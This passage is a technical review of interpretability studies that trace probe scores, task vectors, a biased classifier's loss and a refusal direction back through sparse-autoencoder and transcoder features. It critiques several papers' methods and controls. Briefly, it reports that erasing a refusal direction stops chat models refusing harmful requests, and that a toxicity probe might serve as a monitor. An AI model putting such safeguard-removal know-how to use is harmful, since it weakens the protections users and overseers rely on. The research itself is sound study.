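| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
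| Painters | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The figures are the percentages of attempted swaps that produced the intended answer. The groups did far better than either control on state capitals and books, but the gap was much smaller for painters. Birardi and Paulo also let attention change, so the setup didn't force the direct effects. They searched for the best amplification strength and combination of groups for each swap, which raises the success rate, but they did the same for the random sets.

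For a probe, the equivalent control would ablate features with low importance in the graph, matched to the chosen features by layer and by the length of the vector they write. If ablating them lowers θᵀx as much as ablating the chosen features does, the graph hasn't identified features that are especially important to θᵀx.

To test whether the graph is specific to θ, the researcher needs to trace other directions on the same prompt, since random features don't test this. Every direction seeded at the same layer and position draws on the same active features and the same edges between them. On the toxic quotation, even a meaningless direction may therefore produce a graph with readable features for insults and harassment complaints, so a readable graph is poor evidence that those features explain toxicity.

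This can happen in the running example. Take u = (0.6, 0.48, 0, −0.64), which has the same length as θ. The dictionary covers 59% of u, the same geometric fraction as for θ, but the cosine between u and θ is −0.28. The edges to u are 3.0 for A, 1.168 for B and −0.64 for the error node. A is still the largest contributor and has the same edge as it did for θ, because it writes a long vector in a dimension that u and θ share. Ablating A would lower both scores equally.

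A fair control is a set of many random directions of the same length as θ, decomposed with the same procedure and number of features, and filtered to those with about the same covered share as θ. The shares need to match because a direction that the dictionary covers badly tends to have a worse graph for reasons unrelated to the concept. Directions from probes trained on shuffled labels are a harder control, as they are for coverage.

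The comparison should include the size of the edges to r, the error share, and the effect of ablating the top features. An unusually large edge from A to θ, compared with A's edges to the controls, supports a specific link between A and θ. If the controls produce equally concentrated graphs with the same features at the top, the graph mostly lists the features that are strongly active on the prompt. Dividing each score by its standard deviation across ordinary prompts makes the effects easier to compare.

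### Repeating the analysis with a second dictionary

A further test is to rebuild the graph with a dictionary trained from different random starting weights. Most evidence on how much this matters comes from SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine of at least 0.7 with those of a single feature in the other SAE. Only 42% of features were shared for an SAE with about 32,000 features on Pythia 160M, and 30% for one with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

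Training more SAEs helped, but with nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no match in the other eight. Many unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while its closest partner in another SAE responded to fragments of words. A feature with a sensible label therefore may not appear again when another SAE is trained. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a full list of the features the model uses.

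The choice of SAE affects these figures. Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. An older type of SAE was more stable than the newer one used for the main figures. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed, so comparing two of them could make features look more reproducible than they are.

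Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated, for each feature, the chance that a new SAE would contain a similar one, which averaged about 75%. They used a looser standard of similarity than Paulo and Belrose, ignoring encoder vectors, and their SAEs were smaller. More importantly, removing the features that nearly always reappeared damaged the reconstructions and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable features.

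The unstable features differed individually between SAEs, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space each time, so they weren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues think different SAEs divide the same region in different ways. Similarly, in the earlier example with the extra feature e, both lists of features give the same θ̂, so every edge to θ̂ is the same too.

The cosine between the two dictionaries' versions of θ̂ is a better comparison than the number of features they share. Unstable features still deserve attention when the concept is toxicity. Gerasimov and colleagues found that many of them respond to rare strings of letters, and slurs are often rare strings. These features may have a large effect on a particular prompt even if their average effect is small.

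Comparing the graphs themselves also requires a second set of transcoders, and the results for SAEs may not carry over to them exactly. With any per-layer transcoder, the features, offset and error at one MLP add up to its true output, so two graphs will always agree on how much each MLP contributes directly to θ. It's more informative to compare how much of the score each graph traces to each word and the effects each predicts for an ablation. If the features differ but the predictions agree and hold in the model, the feature names probably depend on how the dictionary divides the space. If the predictions conflict, an intervention can show which graph, if either, is closer to the truth.

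### A description of the tool or of the model

Some researchers will conclude that a graph built from a dictionary describes the dictionary rather than the model. Its nodes depend partly on a random seed, its error terms contain whatever the features miss, and its paths may be ones that the model doesn't take. On this view, seeding with θ gives an exact account of the wrong model. Olah doesn't go that far, but he considers faithfulness the most serious concern about transcoders. An SAE only describes what an activation contains, so an odd choice of features may be unhelpful without being false, whereas a transcoder graph describes how the model computes, and that description can be wrong.

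On the opposing view, a graph is a source of hypotheses, and an approximate graph is useful wherever its predictions hold in the model. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, gives an example with the Dallas prompt. The graph suggests that the model goes from Dallas to Texas, then combines Texas with "capital" to reach Austin. Suppressing the features for "capital" made the model answer "Texas", and suppressing those for Texas made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York. Lin calls these results strong evidence but not proof.

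Ameisen and colleagues got a similarly specific result when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Their graph had separate paths for the last digit and for the rough size of the answer. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 changed only the last digit of the answer, from 95 to 98. It's hard to see how a graph that described only the transcoder could have predicted this result.

The second view seems right for claims that someone has tested, but those are usually a small part of the graph. Lin's two interventions support a path of a few steps, while a pruned graph can contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. They also used a simple prompt, the kind that transcoders handle best. Someone who relies on a toxicity probe as a monitor needs the explanation to hold on disguised or unusual text, where reconstruction is worse and the mechanisms are more likely to differ. At least some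 of the interventions should therefore use such prompts.

The researcher can also test the graph's main claim without a transcoder, by changing the text and measuring θᵀx in the original model. If the graph for the toxic quotation traces the score to the insult, replacing the insult with a harmless remark of similar length should lower θᵀx a lot, while replacing "harassment report" with "weekly report" should lower it only a little. If the second change lowers the score more than the first, the graph's explanation is wrong, even if its edges add up correctly.

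## Published traces that start from a probe or steering vector

Palit and colleagues built attribution graphs from probe scores. Three other projects used SAE features and gradients to trace a model's loss on simple tasks, a classifier's loss, and a refusal direction. The four projects differ a lot in how closely the traced quantity matches the vector of interest and in how rigorously the researchers tested the result.

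### Concept-targeted attribution

Palit and colleagues seed an attribution graph with a probe score, a method they call concept-targeted attribution. They tried it on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B with four concepts. For toxicity, they used the pairs of toxic sentences and detoxified rewrites described in the first section, and for sentiment, they used positive and negative film reviews. For reasoning, they contrasted questions that require combining several facts with questions that require only one. For truthfulness, they pooled true and false statements of three kinds, including ones about cities and Spanish-English translations, so that the probe wouldn't depend on one topic.

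They placed each probe at the layer where the average score of the positive examples rose most steeply, provided that accuracy there was close to its peak. In Gemma this gave layer 22 for toxicity, 21 for sentiment, 15 for reasoning and 14 for truthfulness, with accuracies between 80% and 90%. The probes were weaker in Llama, where sentiment reached 63% and truthfulness only 55%, little better than guessing. These accuracies are for the covariance-corrected direction, not the one they traced.

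For each prompt, Palit and colleagues built one graph from the probe score and another from the logit of the next token. They then removed the features that appeared only in the probe graph, only in the logit graph, or in both. The table gives their results for Gemma. Each of the last three columns shows the probe score after removal and the percentage of prompts on which the predicted token changed.

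| Concept | Score before | Probe-only features removed | Logit-only features removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

Toxicity is the clearest case. Removing about 190 probe-only features cut the toxicity score by 60% without changing any predicted tokens, while removing about 347 logit-only features changed every predicted token and lowered the score by less than 1%. This is good evidence for the token bottleneck, because a graph seeded with the logit would have left out features that supply much of the toxicity score.

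Palit and colleagues go further and conclude that models use "causally non-overlapping circuits" to represent a concept and to choose the next token. The last column of the table contradicts this. Removing the shared toxicity features lowered the score slightly more than removing the probe-only ones, although there were fewer shared features (about 166). For truthfulness, removing the shared features lowered the score by 93%, against 29% for the probe-only features. Sentiment was the only concept for which the probe-only features mattered more.

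Part of the pattern also follows from the design. Removing a feature in a layer after the probe can't change the probe score. Gemma has eleven layers after the truthfulness probe, and if the logit graphs cover the whole model, as they usually do, many of the logit-only features may be in those layers. The probe-only features are by definition ones that pruning left out of the logit graph, so we expect removing them to change few tokens.

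A random-ablation control like the one in the previous section would help here, but Palit and colleagues don't report one. They compare against random features only by frequency, finding that the features that best predicted the probe score appeared in the graphs 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature.

The paper also reports that the truthfulness and reasoning graphs shared less than 7% of their features at any pair of layers. This would be strong evidence that the graphs are specific to the concept if both came from the same prompt, but the paper doesn't make clear whether they did. Graphs of different prompts would share few features regardless of the seed.

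Palit and colleagues also don't say whether they froze attention patterns during the ablations, or how they avoided double counting for features that write to several layers. They don't give the classification thresholds, so we can't tell whether a toxicity score of 41.3 still counts as toxic. They report using 50 prompts per concept, but 17%, 25% and 67% aren't possible with 50, so those percentages presumably come from fewer prompts.

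In Llama, removing the logit-only features again changed every predicted token, but removing the probe-only features had mixed results. The toxicity score fell from 0.43 to −0.10. The truthfulness graph had only about 11 probe-only features, and removing them made no measurable difference. For sentiment, where all the test prompts were negative reviews, the score went from −0.47 to 2.40. It passed zero and ended five times as far from it, although Palit and colleagues describe the change as a rise toward zero. The ablation may have pushed the activation somewhere unusual instead of only removing a signal.

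### The error share and the traced vector

Palit and colleagues seed their graphs with θ directly and never decompose it, so they have no θ̂ and no uncovered remainder to measure. The important gap is the error nodes' share of the score, which they don't report. They also don't report replacement or completeness scores for the probe graphs.

The error nodes' contribution can't be calculated from the ablations. Removing the two sets of features in Gemma's sentiment graphs lowered the score by 40.4 and 27.7, which add up to more than twice the original score of 28.3. Perhaps embeddings, constant offsets, pruned features and errors together contributed a large negative amount, or the two effects may overlap because later features depend on both sets. Either explanation is compatible with large or small error nodes.

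It's also unclear exactly which vector Palit and colleagues traced. Their appendix describes the seed as the raw difference of means, scaled to length one. The main text adds a Gram–Schmidt step, which takes the concepts in order and removes from each direction any component along the earlier ones. Gram–Schmidt makes vectors perpendicular whatever they were like before, so only the cosines from before this step could support the paper's claim that the model itself keeps the concepts nearly perpendicular. The paper bases that claim on the cosines after the step, where the largest absolute value between two concepts was 0.069.

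If the original cosines were also around 0.07, the step would remove about half a percent of a direction's squared length for each earlier concept, and it would hardly matter which version they traced. If the cosines were large, a later concept's direction could have lost something important, such as whatever truthfulness shares with reasoning.

### Predicting accuracy from the graph

Palit and colleagues also asked whether the shape of a probe graph predicts the probe's accuracy. They built about 10,400 graphs, using 100 prompts per concept at every layer of Gemma. They described each graph with 35 statistics, such as node count, edge density and how much of the influence was concentrated in a few nodes. Averaging over prompts left about a hundred data points, one for each combination of concept and layer.

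A gradient-boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, predicted the accuracy of held-out points with a rank correlation (ρ) of 0.91 and an R² of 0.84. A linear model reached 0.65 and 0.33. Predicting each layer's average accuracy across concepts gave a correlation of only 0.08, so depth alone doesn't explain the result. Accurate layers tended to have graphs in which a few strong features had most of the influence.

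These figures are probably too optimistic, because the test held out individual layers. When the model predicted toxicity accuracy at layer 15, it could have trained on layers 14 and 16. From about layer 8 on, the graphs at adjacent layers shared roughly 90% of their features, so much of the task may have been interpolation.

Holding out a whole concept is a fairer test. Palit and colleagues report encouraging correlations of 0.93 to 0.95 for sentiment and reasoning in Gemma, but give no figures for toxicity or truthfulness. In Llama, the correlations for held-out concepts ranged from −0.74 to 0.48.

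They suggest that graph structure could serve as a "probe-free" indicator of how well a model has learned a concept. However, building the graph requires θ, and finding θ requires labelled examples, which could be used to measure accuracy directly. The accuracy they predict is also that of the covariance-corrected direction, not the traced one. The result may therefore reflect how separable the classes are at a layer more than it reflects the particular direction in the graph.

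### What the probes respond to

In a second analysis, Palit and colleagues tried to predict a single prompt's probe score from the features in its graph. This worked well for toxicity, where the rank correlation was above 0.66 at every layer and peaked at 0.86. For truthfulness, the correlation peaked at 0.66. For sentiment, R² reached only 0.23 and was 0.08 at the layer they had chosen for the probe. For reasoning, R² never exceeded 0.14.

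The weak predictions mean that a short list of feature names explains the sentiment and reasoning scores poorly. The graph could still be right, because the model was given only which features were present, not how strongly they fired, and had 100 prompts from which to learn 100 feature weights.

Most of the toxicity signal came from two features at layer 0. Palit and colleagues describe one as firing on insults about people's mental capacity and the other on expletives and slurs. If so, a probe at layer 22 relies heavily on vocabulary that the model could recognise at its first layer. Palit and colleagues say their paired data isolate the intent to harm, but the sentences in a pair still differ in their swear words, so a probe can do well by detecting those.

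In the toxic quotation example, a probe that responds to offensive vocabulary would react to the remark and not to the harassment report around it, but it might miss contempt in polite language. Palit and colleagues use the quotation only to motivate the method. Their experiments use sentences from the four datasets, so the quotation example still needs testing.

The other traces also point to quirks of the data. A feature for binary comparisons, such as "formal or casual", appeared in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts and in none of the single-fact ones, so the reasoning probe may partly detect the format of a question. One of the main features for false statements fires on place names. True statements about cities also contain place names, so this feature alone can't separate true statements from false ones.

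All of this depends on the feature descriptions, and some of them conflict within the paper:

| Feature | One description | Another description |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, number 4345 | Expletives and slurs | The style of film reviews |
| Layer 1, number 3007 | Proper names and academic institutions | French names and French text |
| Layer 9, number 14198 | Factual claims in the style of news reports | City names |

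The first conflict is the most serious because it concerns one of the two main toxicity features. That feature appeared in the graphs of 87 out of 100 film reviews, so it can't be specific to slurs. The paper also identifies the comparison feature inconsistently, placing it at layer 11 in the main text and layer 0 in the appendix. Anyone building on these findings should first recheck the activating examples.

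### Task vectors and how to clean them

The task vectors mentioned earlier come from prompts that demonstrate a task by example. After "hot → cold, big → small", a model will continue "fast →" with "slow". Averaging the activations at the arrows over many such prompts gives a vector. Adding it at the arrow of a prompt without examples can get the model to do the task. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) investigated which features make up these vectors and which computations produce them.

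An earlier post on the same project, *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning*, gives more detail on why SAE reconstructions of these vectors steered badly. On Phi-3 Mini, the encoder returned about 100 active features. These included features for the task, but in some cases about 30 others were stronger. The stronger features fired on many kinds of text or on repeated patterns. Gradient pursuit didn't help, because it picked the same strong features first.

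The failure has a different cause from the one Mayne and colleagues identified for differences between activations. A task vector is an average of activations, so it still contains the default component found in the encoder's usual inputs. Kharlapenko and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the averaging, which mixes activations from many prompts into a vector unlike any one of them.

Their solution, task-vector cleaning, fits the coefficients to the model's behaviour:

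minimise loss(Σ cᵢdᵢ) + λ Σ |cᵢ|

The first term measures how badly the model predicts the right answers when the researchers add Σ cᵢdᵢ at the arrow in prompts that contain no examples. The second term favours using few features, as in the lasso. The search starts from the encoder's coefficients, because random starting values didn't work, and adjusts them by gradient descent on 24 input–answer pairs. For Gemma 1 2B, this took about 40 seconds per task.

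In Phi-3 Mini, cleaning reduced the number of features from about 100 to between 8 and 15, many of them clearly related to the task. Kharlapenko and colleagues later cut the number of active features by 50–80% across several Gemma models and Phi-3 while preserving the vectors' effect on the loss. The cleaned vectors often did better than the originals.

That last result is a reason for caution, because an accurate approximation should do about as well as the original. The lasso penalises the distance between θ̂ and θ, but cleaning has no such term and optimises for a high behavioural share regardless of the geometric share. *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning* compares the method to fine-tuning and rates its faithfulness to the original vector as "low". Cleaned vectors also worked at much earlier layers than the originals, so cleaning must have changed something that affects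 the model's behaviour.

However, the method doesn't seem to create a new mechanism. When the researchers inserted a cleaned vector at layer 4 of Phi-3 Mini, many of the features in an ordinary task vector became active at layer 18. The cleaned features are therefore good candidates for what the model uses, even if their weighted sum is not a decomposition of θ.

Cleaning also requires a behaviour to optimise. Steering vectors provide one because they change what the model does, whereas a probe only produces a score. The nearest equivalent for a probe would be to choose the coefficients that minimise its classification error, which would amount to training a new probe on a few features.

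### A circuit for the task

The cleaned vectors contained what Kharlapenko and colleagues call task-execution features, which fire just before the model completes a task. In ordinary text, for example, an antonym feature fires on "and" in "hot and cold". In prompts with examples, about 90% of these features' total activation fell on the arrows. Adding one of them usually improved performance only on its own task and closely related ones. Subtracting them was less informative, because subtracting many unrelated features also hurt performance.

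To find what activates these features, Kharlapenko and colleagues adapted a method from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which had tested it on a much smaller model. The method uses the same kind of gradient estimates as the SAE graphs described earlier, and works for any number computed from the model's activations. They chose the model's loss on the answers in the prompt, so their circuit explains how well the model does the task and doesn't start from the task vector or the execution features.

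They judge the circuit by its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the full model's performance, m(C) is its performance with only the circuit's features kept, and m(∅) is its performance with none of them. Circuits of 500 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.6 on new prompts. The missing 0.4 reflects both what the dictionaries fail to reconstruct and the features that were too weak to be included in the circuit, so it doesn't measure reconstruction error alone.

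The search covered only layers 10 to 17 of the model's 18, partly because the gradient estimates agreed poorly with real ablations in the early layers. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) proposes sparse regression as a less compute-intensive alternative to ablations for estimating the links between SAE features.

The circuit also contained task-detection features, which fire on the answers in the examples. For instance, an antonym detector fires on "cold" when it completes an antonym pair. Kharlapenko and colleagues removed the directions of these features and measured the execution features one layer later. For most tasks, the matching execution features became much less active. The links were unusually weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form.

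This comes closer than the circuit itself to showing what produces the vector. The test covers only a short path, though, and the researchers fixed the attention patterns, which makes it easier to pass. They also ran a good test of specificity, in which they removed each task's most important nodes until faithfulness fell to 0.3, then measured the damage to the other tasks. The damage was mostly limited to similar tasks, such as other translations. Palit and colleagues could do the same with their four probes by removing the toxicity features and measuring the sentiment score on the same prompts.

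### A profession classifier that relied on gender

Marks and colleagues applied their method to a linear classifier that predicts from a short biography whether someone is a nurse or a professor. Its input is the average activation over all tokens at layer 4 of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. In the classifier's training data, gender predicted profession perfectly. On balanced data, its answers matched the person's profession only 62% of the time but their gender 87% of the time.

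The trace starts from the classifier's loss, but this is nearly the same as starting from a probe score. For a logistic classifier with labels y = ±1, the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation is

−(1 − p) y θ

where p is the probability it gives to the correct label. On a single prompt, plain gradients of the loss and of the probe score therefore rank features by size in the same order. Averaged over many prompts, the loss gives less weight to those that the classifier gets right with confidence.

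The graph's nodes include SAE errors as well as features. Although these errors account for 1–15% of the variance in the activations, removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model on a grammar task. On the same task, a circuit of under 100 features could explain most of the model's performance, but the 86-node circuit that Marks and colleagues kept small enough to label by hand had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

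They used the classifier's circuit to edit the classifier, a procedure they call SHIFT. Someone inspects the most influential features, removes those judged irrelevant to the task, and optionally retrains the classifier. In this case they removed 55 features, mostly to do with gender.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
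| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The worst group is the combination of gender and profession on which the classifier performs worst. After retraining, the edited classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data, although nobody used balanced data to choose the features. This is a demanding test of a trace because it checks a practical prediction about how the classifier will behave on people unlike those in its training data.

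However, the task was very easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* repeated the edit but removed only the 10 token-embedding features, and reached 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% on the worst group. Removing only the other 45 features gave 84% and 58.5%. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies and then training a probe at layer 1 worked better than either, with 93.7% and 89.2%.

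One commenter agrees that deleting words works about as well, but replies that this requires knowing about the gender problem in advance, while a trace can reveal a problem nobody has noticed. That seems right, and the word deletion also supports the trace, since the graph traced the bias to features for gendered words and removing those words removed the bias. But a trace that ends at the embeddings hardly tests whether the method can follow a computation through many layers. The toxicity probe, with its two features at layer 0, has the same limitation.

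### Features upstream of refusal

Refusal probably needs more computation than detecting a pronoun. Arditi and colleagues had earlier found that in many chat models a single direction largely controls refusal. Adding the direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, and erasing it stops the model from refusing harmful ones. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) looked for what produces this direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

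They took θ as a difference of means at layer 15, at the last token of the prompt template. They computed the gradient g of the score θᵀx with respect to the layer 5 activations and ranked the SAE features at that layer by gᵀdᵢ, summed over the prompt's tokens. Because they froze nothing, the gradient includes every path from layer 5 to layer 15, including those through changes in the attention patterns.

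The ranking also leaves out each feature's activation, so it orders features by their effect per unit of activation. A feature that never fired can therefore rank first.

Lee, Breck and Arditi chose three harmless prompts that they thought were close to the border of refusal. The model answered all three.

| Prompt | Some of the top features |
|---|---|
| A strategy for hugging a person | Sexual content, sexual violence, domination |
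| A lab experiment on a new bacterium | Death, infectious disease, apocalypse |
| Getting a client to pay for a service | Danger, scams, secrecy |

These are all plausible ways to misread the request as harmful. For the hugging prompt, the features with the most negative values were about greetings, farewells and friendly gestures.

Adding one of the top features at layer 5, usually at its highest known activation, made the model refuse. The refusals matched the feature's topic. With the scam feature, for example, the model said it wouldn't help to scam people, although the user had only asked about payment for a service. On the hugging prompt, randomly chosen features had a smaller effect on the refusal score than the top features did.

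One commenter noted that the wording of a refusal is weak evidence about its cause, because a model may generate the reason after its refusal is already determined. The change in the refusal score is better evidence, but neither shows why the model refuses harmful requests, since it had answered all three prompts. Lee, Breck and Arditi suspect that gradients would be less useful on prompts the model already refuses, because the score may already be saturated. For those prompts, a more direct test would be to multiply gᵀdᵢ by each feature's activation and then remove the top features.

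The ranking has no error term because its entries aren't meant to add up to the score. The list would look just as sensible if the dictionary lacked the most important concept. Computing gᵀε, where ε is the SAE's error at layer 5, would show how strongly that error pushed toward or away from refusal. The researchers describe their choice of layer 5 as arbitrary and warn that three handmade prompts aren't representative. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examines how upstream and downstream features relate in two chat models, and tests refusal features on several datasets of harmful requests.

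### The four projects compared

| Study | Seed | Dictionary | Reported gap | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palit and colleagues | Probe score from a difference of means | CLTs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B | No error share | Removing features found in the probe graph, the logit graph or both, without a random control |
| Kharlapenko and colleagues | The model's loss on the examples' answers, with the task vector decomposed separately | SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 1 2B | Faithfulness of 0.6 with 500 nodes | Removing features and measuring the effect on later features and other tasks |
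| Marks and colleagues | The loss of a biased classifier | SAEs for Pythia-70M | SAE errors of 1–15% of activation variance | Accuracy of the edited classifier on balanced data |
| Lee, Breck and Arditi | Score along the refusal direction at layer 15 | An SAE at layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B | None | Adding features on three prompts, with random features for comparison |
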